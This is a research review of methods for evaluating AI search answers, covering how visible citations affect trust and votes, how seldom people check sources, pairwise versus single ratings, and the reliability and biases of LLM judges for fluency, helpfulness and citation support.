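Trained annotators in *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a 1-to-5 scale to score the citations in answers from four language models, including GPT-4o. Of the statements they rated, 62% got a 5 and 10% got a 1. Three annotators scored each statement, and they agreed fairly closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77).

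An automatic version of citation recall correlated with these scores at only 0.41 for single statements and 0.22 for whole answers. Some of the mismatch must come from the program's mistakes, but the annotators also considered more than whether a source supported the statement. *CiteEval* gives the example of a science-fiction film script cited for the concept of inertia. The script may support the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. The annotators also marked citations down for being redundant and answers down for omitting a more credible source that the system had found.

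## Does seeing the citations change the rating?

Visible citations make people trust an answer slightly more, and a bad citation has little effect on how they judge the answer because few people open the links. The evidence comes from trust ratings and votes between pairs of answers, so the effect on helpfulness ratings is less certain. Researchers should show the citations if they want to know how people react to the product, but hide them, as Liu and colleagues did in their audit, if they want to judge the writing.

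### The text or the product

The invented library answer gives a closing time and cites a history of the building. If the citation is hidden, a rater can judge only the text. If a small citation number follows the sentence, the rater may assume that the closing time comes from a timetable and choose a higher mark. If the page's title is also visible, the rater may doubt that a history of the building would give Saturday hours and choose a lower mark. A rater who opens the page will find that it doesn't give a closing time.

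When raters can see the citations, their ratings depend on how the system displays the citations and whether the raters open them. These ratings are closer to a real user's impression but harder to interpret, because a high rating could be for the text or for the links.

Hiding the citations also suited the audit's comparison of perceived utility with citation precision. If visible links had raised the utility ratings, the comparison would have reflected people's reactions to the links as well as the relationship between text quality and citation quality.

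### Two experiments on trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. One randomly chosen group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. The other groups tested different features.

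Participants used seven-point agreement items to rate whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for "biased" and averaged the five, so the combined measure is a Likert scale in the strict sense.

Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects have p-values below 0.001 in the main analysis, which treats each person's nine ratings as independent. Li and Aral also randomly reshuffled the group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce such differences. That test gave p-values of 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing, so the effects are probably real but less certain than the main analysis suggests.

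To test the effect of bad citations, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of 0.01, so a bad link may cancel anywhere from none to half of the gain from having links. The other links in each answer were unchanged, so the result does not show how people would react if every citation were bad.

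One of Google's original answers, about government policy to fight inflation, was already faulty. It included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and it cited an article about deflation. Yet the question was one of only three on which links significantly raised trust.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how the number and relevance of citations affect trust. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote answers of at most three sentences, and a program then searched the web for matching pages. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For some participants, the program swapped in links from other people's questions, so someone who asked how far away the moon is could get a link about cooking.

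Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 lower than those with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 higher than those with none.

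Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence is weak. They report no test of the 0.13-point gap. Its standard error is about 0.1, judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, so the gap could easily be due to chance. They did compare answers without citations to answers whose random citations people had checked, and found no significant difference.

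The "valid" citations in this experiment were the top search results for the answer, and some may not have supported it. The experiment therefore compares relevant links with irrelevant ones, which is not quite the same as comparing supported claims with unsupported ones.

### How large is the effect, and for whom?

The table converts the results to a five-point scale like the audit's by assuming that a change covers the same share of each scale. The converted figures are only a rough guide.

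| Comparison | Change in trust | Same change on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral: links, compared with none | +0.09 of 7 points | +0.06 |
| Li and Aral: one bad link, compared with all valid | −0.02 of 7 points (not significant) | −0.01 |
| Ding and colleagues: relevant citations, compared with none | +0.39 of 10 points | +0.18 |
| Ding and colleagues: random citations, compared with none | +0.13 of 10 points (not tested) | +0.06 |

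So answers with bad citations scored about 0.05 points higher than answers with none, and the true difference could be zero. Relevant citations may have had a larger effect in the second experiment because the answers were short or because people asked questions they cared about. Li and Aral also warned participants at the start that they might see fictitious information, which could have made them more cautious.

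In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust more among people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. How often people used AI made no significant difference. Crowdworkers who have spent hours checking citations, like those in the audit, may well react differently from any of these groups.

The effect probably also depends on the question. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people judged the same pair of answers before and after the researchers added explanations. Naming the sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation did, but only on factual or technical questions. Li and Aral's results don't fit that pattern well. Links significantly raised trust in an answer to a political question about civilian oversight of the police, but not in one about vaccine schedules.

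### Votes between two answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured preference instead of trust. Its website showed each user answers from two unnamed AI systems with web search, and the user could vote for the better one. The researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in 2025. Users asked their own questions, so unlike most paid raters, they knew what they needed.

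Miroyan and colleagues then estimated how features of the answers related to the votes. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship, and a positive one means answers with more of the feature tended to win.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Number of claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 |
| Number of claims to which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 |
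| Number of claims that the cited page contradicts | Not significant |

If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would beat an otherwise equal answer about 55% of the time. The figure is 57% for both supported claims and claims with irrelevant citations.

Those two figures are strikingly close, but this does not prove that irrelevant citations win votes. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind, so people may have been voting for the extra information. Longer answers also won more often. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. The results on whether cited pages supported their claims come from only about 800 conversations, and a language model made those judgments.

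"Irrelevant" also covers some near misses, such as a page on a related subject or one that says something subtly different from the claim. A user would have to open the page and read it closely to notice the mismatch.

Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini, one with web search and one without, on a general chat site. They switched off the citations because they expected them to bias the votes. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties. On the search site, where citations were visible, the version without search lost to other systems by 126 votes to 90. Visible citations could explain part of this difference, but the questions and opponents also differed.

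### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Pew's data, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Many of those searches were presumably for things nobody would bother to check, but at a rate this low, most bad citations go unnoticed.

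People in studies check citations more often, though still not much. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). Of the people shown five citations, 58% did this at least once, compared with 25% of those shown one. More citations may therefore lead people to check more, even if they don't add trust.

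In Li and Aral's experiment, people shown links made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each answer. The difference shrank as they worked through the questions. But even on the first answer, when they were clicking most, people who saw a bad link did not trust the answer significantly less.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, watched 21 people use YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity and compare it with Google. All had or were working towards a PhD, and they asked questions in their own fields and on debated topics. They thought aloud during 90-minute video calls, and the researchers encouraged them to open links. They still opened only about one source per question on the answer engines, compared with nearly four on Google. Some of that gap is expected, because people have to open pages to get an answer from an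 ordinary search engine.

One participant explained, "you see a citation, you assume it's a valid source". Another felt convinced by an answer's confident tone before looking at the source, but began to doubt the answer after finding that the source was bad. All 21 participants found citations that did not match the text. One knew that a statement was true but could not find it on the cited page.

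Venkit and colleagues also had participants ask questions about debated topics that leaned towards or against their own opinion, such as why zoos should or should not exist. Participants opened an average of 0.48 sources when the question matched their opinion and 1.72 when it did not. Readers are therefore more likely to miss a bad citation when it seems to confirm what they already believe.

### Does checking lower the rating?

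Ding and colleagues found that people trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. This could be because checking revealed problems, or because people check answers they already doubt. The researchers favour the second explanation, which fits their finding that people's trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall significantly after they checked a random citation.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to check the sources or not, so they can't separate the two explanations. Łajewska and Balog collected judgements before and after people saw the sources, but seeing a source is different from opening it and finding that it doesn't support the claim.

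### Whether to show the citations

The experiments measured trust, which is related to perceived utility but not the same. Łajewska and Balog note that someone may find a summary useful as a quick overview but not trust it for an important decision. They also mention earlier work in which explanations made answers seem more useful. Visible citations therefore probably raise helpfulness ratings too, by an unknown amount.

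Even a small effect could change a close ranking. YouChat, which often gave no citations, led perplexity.ai by 0.06 points for perceived utility in the audit. If visible citations raised helpfulness ratings as much as links raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, perplexity.ai would roughly tie with YouChat. With the larger effect that Ding and colleagues found for relevant citations, NeevaAI would also pass YouChat, but Bing Chat would still be behind.

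Researchers should therefore hide the citations when they are studying how well systems write, or whether well-written answers also tend to have good citations. If they want to know which product people prefer, they should show the citations as users would see them and report how many raters opened a source. Raters may check sources more than ordinary users do, because they know they are being paid to judge.

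Researchers interested in both can show the citations to a random half of the raters. As when comparing two systems, small differences take many ratings to detect. Detecting a difference of 0.06 points takes about 5,000 answers in each half, and detecting one of 0.18 points takes about 500.

There isn't enough evidence to recommend that every study record ratings both before and after source checking. None of these studies measured how much a rating changes when raters have to check the sources, and the second rating could also be biased. A rater who has just spent three minutes finding bad citations may guess that the researchers expect a lower mark, while another may repeat the first mark to seem consistent.

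Asking workers to rate helpfulness again after they check the citations would still be worth trying on a sample of answers in an audit like that of Liu and colleagues. Their workers had to open the cited pages anyway, so the second rating would add only a few seconds per answer. To find out whether the first rating influences the second, the researchers could have some workers rate the answer only after checking.

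## What can be asked instead, and can a model do the rating?

To find out which of two good answers is better, researchers should usually ask people to compare them, because people agree more on comparisons than on ratings of single answers. A language model can do some of this work much more cheaply. Its scores tend to rank systems roughly as people's scores do, but they are less reliable for single answers, especially when all the answers are fairly good.

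The invented answer about red wine on a carpet shows what each method can fix. Its four sentences, about pigments, nylon, salt and drying stains, are in good English, but they don't follow from one another or give any advice. Suppose the last sentence also cites a page about carpet factories that doesn't mention stains.

| Method | What happens with the stain answer | Problem it fixes | Problem it leaves |
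|---|---|---|---|
| Separate item-specific questions | A rater marks it "very fluent" but "not at all cohesive" | One rating no longer covers two qualities | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Pairwise comparison | A rater says whether it is easier to follow than another answer | Strict and generous raters can pick the same winner | Both answers may be poor |
| Explained rating | A rater marks Neutral and writes "facts, but no instructions" | Researchers can see why the answer lost marks | Writing takes time, and someone has to turn the reasons into scores |
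| Magnitude estimation | A rater gives it 40, compared with 100 for a reference answer | There is no top option for good answers to crowd into | Raters may still disagree about what "helpful" means |
| LLM judge | A model scores it from 1 to 5 | Rating thousands of answers costs little | The model has biases of its own |
| Support check | A person or a model compares the last sentence with the cited page | The bad citation comes to light | The result doesn't show whether the answer is useful |

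### Comparing two answers

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues tested pairwise comparison on a large scale in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model writes its answer from documents that a search has found.) They used 65 topics with six answers each, and each answer was about 250 words long. For each topic, freelance writers wrote a bulleted list, an essay and a news article, and GPT-4o also wrote one of each.

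Six answers make 15 pairs. With some pairs repeated in reverse order, there were 1,352 pairs in all. Five crowdworkers answered seven questions about each pair, giving 47,320 judgements. They could choose a neutral option on every question except the one about overall quality.

The table shows how well the workers agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The middle column leaves out roughly the least competent quarter of the workers. The last column also leaves out the least competent workers, and comes from a pilot in which workers rated 47 single answers on the same qualities.

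| "Which response ..." | Comparison, all workers | Comparison, better workers | Single ratings, better workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "better answers the query?" | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| "is easier to follow?" | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| "has a more consistent writing style?" | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| "looks at more aspects of the topic?" | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| "explains things more in detail?" | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
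| "is clearer about how different views fit together?" | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| "is better overall?" | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

Among the better workers, agreement was roughly twice as high with comparisons as with single ratings. The single ratings in the pilot used item-specific scales with four options, ranging for example from "very basic" to "very detailed", so an agree-disagree format did not cause their low agreement.

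The agreement figures for the better workers are probably too high for both methods. The program had no answer key, so it estimated each worker's competence from how well their choices matched other people's, and removing workers who often disagree with the rest is bound to raise agreement. But Gienapp and colleagues made the same correction for both methods, so the advantage of comparison is probably real, although the pilot was small.

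Some of the disagreement came from pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. For about a fifth of the pairs, the crowdworkers reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs as experts. They barely agreed with one another (an average alpha of 0.03) and chose the neutral option more often than the crowdworkers did. This suggests that the answers in these pairs were about equally good and that researchers should allow ties, as Steen and Markert's trouble with forced rankings also suggests. The experts judged only these difficult pairs, so the result doesn't show whether they and the crowdworkers would pick the same winners in ordinary ones.

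Workers may also have read too quickly. They spent an average of 25 minutes on 15 pairs, or 100 seconds per pair. Most adults read about 400 words in that time, but each pair contained about 500 words and came with seven questions.

Even so, the workers distinguished between the qualities. Their choices on "is easier to follow?" and "looks at more aspects of the topic?" correlated at only 0.18. The order of the two answers on the screen barely affected how well workers agreed.

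Each comparison cost about 6 cents per question, or 30 cents when five people judged it. Single ratings in the pilot cost about 12 cents each, but researchers need fewer of them. Six answers make 15 pairs, so covering one topic with seven questions and five workers costs about $32 with comparisons and $26 with ratings. The number of pairs for n answers is n(n − 1)/2, so the cost gap grows quickly with more systems unless researchers compare only some of the pairs.

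### When both answers are poor

To turn the comparisons into a ranking, Gienapp and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a strength, and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

An answer with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. For each topic, the strongest answer got a grade of 6 and the weakest a grade of 1. GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.2 for overall quality and the freelancers' answers averaged 2.8.

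These grades from 1 to 6 don't show whether any of the answers were good. Their average is always 3.5, whether the six answers are all excellent or all useless. If its rivals were about the history of wine, the stain answer could win every comparison without getting the stain out of the carpet.

Researchers can address this by adding a "both are poor" option or by having people rate a sample of the answers one at a time. The second method takes more work, but it gives a rough idea of how good the winning answers are.

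### Preferences from public websites

Researchers can also collect comparisons that people have already made. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three existing datasets into 1.3 million preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions.

Two of the datasets contain around 50,000 judgements by people who chose between two answers, but these are at most 4% of the total. The other comparisons come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset counts the later comment as the preferred answer, since it had less time to collect votes. But people may vote for a comment because it is funny or because they agree with it, and they may not have read the other one.

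Jahan and colleagues scored a sample of about 5,000 pairs of answers on nine qualities, mostly with programs and language models. They then estimated how well a difference in each quality predicted which answer people preferred. A positive weight means that people tended to prefer the answer with more of that quality.

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
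| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Fluency hardly predicted preferences, which fits the idea that most answers are now fluent enough. The low weight for factuality is more worrying, but a noisy automatic score gets a low weight even if people care about what it is meant to measure. The negative weight for relevance is hard to take literally and probably arises because relevant answers also tend to be coherent and complete, which makes the effects hard to separate.

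### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters' written reasons can show whether two people who chose different options saw the same fault. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, collected 12,600 judgements of answers to questions about news articles. Five crowdworkers marked each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all information, listed what was missing, and explained their choices.

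Several workers noticed that one answer didn't mention that Sherpas might not return, but the workers disagreed about whether the missing information was major or minor.

Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 each worker's rating and explanation, along with the article and a set of rules for scoring the answer from 0 to 100. Under these rules, an answer lost 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part. GPT-4 based its score on the worker's comments instead of judging the answer afresh. Researchers can write or change such rules after the workers have finished.

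Three experts applied the same rules to 145 of the judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 8.1 points. Converting the four options to 100, 70, 30 and 0 gave a difference of 10.1 points. Most of GPT-4's 2-point improvement came from better spacing between the options. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave every "missing minor" rating 78.6 and every "missing major" rating 50.9, GPT-4's averages for those options, the difference was 8.4 points.

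Reasons are therefore more useful for understanding single ratings than for calculating averages. If three raters mark Neutral for the stain answer and two of them write that it gives no instructions, the researcher knows what to fix. If the goal is to compare two systems over a thousand queries, paying people to write a thousand explanations is probably a poor use of money.

### Sliders and reference answers

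Before LLMs were used as judges, researchers who wanted finer ratings often tried continuous scales. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* describes two kinds. With a slider, raters can mark any point between two ends, which lets them express smaller differences than five options allow. With magnitude estimation, they score each text relative to a reference text and can choose their own scale.

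Suppose the reference answer on carpet stains is worth 100. A rater who finds another answer half as helpful gives it 50, and one who finds it twice as helpful gives it 200. The ordinary average is 125, although the two opinions are exact opposites. Researchers therefore usually analyse the scores on a logarithmic scale, which here gives an average of √(50 × 200) = 100.

*RankME*, the 2018 method that made ratings more consistent, combined magnitude estimation with ranking. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes its use in a contest between 20 systems that wrote sentences from records of facts. Workers scored five systems' outputs for the same record at the same time, with ties allowed. They rated naturalness separately from quality and without seeing the record, so they could not mark a sentence down for getting the facts wrong. Researchers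 can use this precaution with any type of scale.

A reference answer can also bias ratings. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) examined whether a fixed reference value of 100 anchors people's scores, pulling them towards that number. For open questions, researchers also have to choose the reference answer, and a long explanation would look worse next to a short practical answer than next to an academic one.

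### What researchers tell an LLM judge

Earlier automatic substitutes for fluency ratings did not use written instructions. One is MAUVE, a program that Gao and colleagues used in their ALCE tests. It scores a large set of texts by how closely they resemble human-written ones, so it can't score a single answer. Its scores also depend on text length, which probably explains why whole search results did badly in those tests.

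LLM judges can score one answer at a time, and researchers can tell them what to ignore. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) published a long prompt for rating fluency with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They instruct the model to disregard accuracy, relevance, helpfulness, length and formality, and explain that a "factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly".

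The prompt defines each score from 1 to 5 by how much a text's problems get in the reader's way. A text with a few slips that a reader can pass over gets a 4, and one with problems that make a reader slow down or go back gets a 3. The model assesses both texts in a sentence or two before scoring them and naming a winner or a tie. In a tie, it also states whether both texts are good, bad or mixed, which solves the main problem with comparisons. It judges each pair in both orders.

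This is much clearer than "The response is fluent and cohesive", but it still combines the same two qualities, because the prompt counts coherence between sentences as part of fluency.

Anand and colleagues used a second prompt to rate relevance, which is fairly close to helpfulness. The judge considers the topic, the requested form and any explicit instructions, and lowers the score of a text that gives mostly background without completing the task. The stain answer would score badly. They told the judge to ignore ordinary factual errors, so an answer could still get a 5 even if its advice would ruin the carpet.

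One of the researchers rated 60 pairs without knowing which system had written which text. In all six comparisons, the researcher and the model favored the same kind of text overall, but the model's average scores were generally further apart. For example, the fluency gap between chat models and base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, was 1.69 points in the model's scores and 0.86 in the researcher's. The samples were not the same, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

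Jahan and colleagues used a much shorter prompt, which asked three models to pick the answer that people would prefer. The models picked correctly 68% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding definitions of the nine qualities to GPT-4o's prompt improved its result by less than half a percentage point.

### How well do LLM judges agree with people?

The agreement varies enormously between studies, and much of the variation probably comes from the texts. Three papers from 2026 report figures for qualities close to fluency:

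- *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) compares scores for 100 answers to questions that take several steps to answer.
- *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) compares scores for 360 conversations with coding assistants.
- *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) covers 100 texts by diffusion language models, which refine a passage in several passes instead of writing it word by word.

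The table adds results for GPT-4o, which made some of the same comparisons as the crowdworkers in Gienapp and colleagues' study. The measures differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

| Study | Measure | Agreement between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* | Correlation | Factuality 0.88, fluency 0.86 |
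| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Weighted kappa | Naturalness 0.70, coherence 0.51 |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | Matching labels | Sentiment 99%, topic 97%, formality 89%, fluency 73% |
| Gienapp and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | Easier to follow 0.16, better answers the query 0.10, better overall 0.06 |

The 73% agreement on fluency is probably too high. The annotators saw the model's label and marked whether they agreed with it, so anyone inclined to agree would have raised the figure. Even so, they accepted only 55% of the cases in which the model gave a 3 out of 5. Very good and very bad texts were easier to rate, and the sample deliberately included all levels of fluency.

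This helps explain why GPT-4o matched people so poorly in Gienapp and colleagues' study. The answers in that study were all reasonably competent, and the workers often disagreed about which was better. A judge that reliably tells broken text from good text may still be little better than chance at choosing between two good answers. Researchers should therefore check a judge on answers as close in quality as the ones they want to compare.

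In that study, GPT-4o also usually chose the same answer whichever quality it was asked about, which suggests that it had a general preference and did not judge each quality separately. Asking all seven questions at once reduced this tendency slightly. The 10,556 judgements cost $44.70 in total, or less than half a cent each, so the savings are large if the judgements are good enough.

Models may rate helpfulness more leniently than people do. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports sufficient agreement between the model and people on fluency, but less on whether a text followed its instruction. In 176 cases, people rated the connection between text and instruction as weak while the model rated it as strong. For example, the model accepted a general definition of the word "belief" as a response to the instruction "Explain a belief", but people did not.

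Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do, but the limit is higher than it may appear. Morabito and colleagues argue that a model can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. However, they compared their model with the consensus of three people, which is less noisy than one person's score. If individual raters correlate at r, an equally good extra rater should correlate with the average of k raters at

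r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.30 and k = 3, this gives 0.41, so a model that reaches only 0.30 is somewhat worse than an ordinary rater.

### Biases, scales and the choice of model

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference in Jahan and colleagues' sample, it picked the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171. Llama 4 was more balanced, picking the longer answer in 232 cases and the shorter one in 199.

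The models also sometimes made circular choices, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. This happened in 4.7% of the tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping the order of the answers lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for Gemini and Llama but not for GPT-4o.

These models are now old. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three prompt lengths and four rating scales. The models rated how positive or how toxic single sentences were, and the researchers compared their scores with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people. On a scale from 1 to 7, a model's average score was typically 0.11 points from the human average.

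Some choices had much larger effects. Changing only the scale could shift a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because 0 suggests "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". The choice of model made the largest difference overall, and no model was best at everything.

Given an answer key, the models also marked answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong with 96.5% accuracy. But two equally accurate models could make opposite mistakes, with one passing wrong answers and the other failing right ones. These results may not carry over to fluency or helpfulness, which have no answer key and on which people agree less, but they suggest that researchers should not switch models or scales halfway through a comparison.

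Model judges may also favour their own writing, which is a concern in Gienapp and colleagues' study because GPT-4o judged answers it had partly written. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite research in which a panel of smaller, more varied models matched people's judgements better than a single large judge did, showed less self-preference and cost less.

A judge can also fail to find differences that researchers would expect. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary answers with answers whose sentences a model had composed separately, without smoothing the links between them. Like the stain answer, these could easily have been disjointed. An LLM judge gave both kinds of answer the same average scores, 1.3 out of 3 for fluency and 3.0 out of 5 for coherence. The links may have been fine, but a fluency score that close to the minimum is strange for text by GPT-4o,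 and the researchers did not check the scores against human ratings.

### Judging whether sources support an answer

Rating support is in some ways a better task for a model than rating helpfulness, because the model can check each sentence against the passage it cites. The largest test used answers from 45 systems in the 2024 RAG track of TREC (the Text Retrieval Conference), in which many teams run their systems on the same questions. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on these answers. For each sentence, both judged whether the first cited passage gave full, partial or no support.

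One topic was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. One answer included the claim that she had become less naive and more careful in choosing partners. In the cited passage, a source called her "way less naive" after a break-up. GPT-4o's rating of "partial support" seems more accurate than the human judge's rating of "no support".

On 22 topics, people judged 6,742 sentences without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and their labels matched the model's 56% of the time. On another 14 topics, people saw the model's label first, and agreement was 72%. Kappa, calculated from the published shares of each label, was about 0.33 in the first group and 0.57 in the second. Part of the rise probably came from people accepting the model's labels, though the topics also differed.

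People who judged without GPT-4o's labels found no support for 35% of the sentences, while GPT-4o labeled 18% as unsupported. Citations would therefore look better in an audit judged by GPT-4o than in one judged by these people.

The two still ranked the systems similarly. For citation precision and recall on the first 22 topics, the rank correlations (Kendall's tau) were 0.88 and 0.89, meaning they put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. For single answers, the correlations were only 0.47 and 0.54. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* found a similar pattern for coherence. Agreement on single conversations was moderate, but the judge put 84% of pairs in the right order when people's ratings of the two systems differed significantly.

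The human judges were not always right. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 cases in which the first judge and GPT-4o disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o in just over half of these cases and with the first judge in about a third. The human judges had sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or counted a shared theme as partial support.

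Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but the second person disagreed with GPT-4o in nearly half of the disputed cases. Checking GPT-4o with another model would not help much, because Llama 3.1 tended to agree with it even in these cases.

Smaller checks give similar results. Wan and colleagues used a model to decide whether sources supported a statement. It was 78% accurate on 50 examples that two people had also judged, though with so few examples the true figure could be from about 67% to 90%. At TREC in 2025, models did worse on the related task of judging how relevant a passage is to a question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports agreement with people of only 0.30 to 0.34 for the best entries.

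### Matching the method to the question

| Research question | Method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does this system write well enough? | Separate item-specific questions on fluency and cohesion | Include some badly written answers to check that raters notice them |
| Which of two good systems writes better? | Pairwise comparison by people | Allow ties, and vary the order of the answers |
| Why do answers lose marks? | Ratings with written reasons | Pay for the extra time, and use a small sample |
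| Which product do people prefer? | Comparison by people who asked the question themselves, with citations visible | Don't treat preference as evidence of accuracy |
| How do dozens of systems rank? | An LLM judge | Compare it with people on answers of similar quality, and keep the model, prompt and scale fixed |
| Do the cited pages support the answer? | Human judges, or a model with human checks | Don't show people the model's label first |
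| Is the answer correct and complete? | Experts, or raters with reliable sources and enough time | Ask about content separately from writing |
| Does the answer help people do something? | A task with a measured result | Ask for perceived helpfulness as well, but report it separately |
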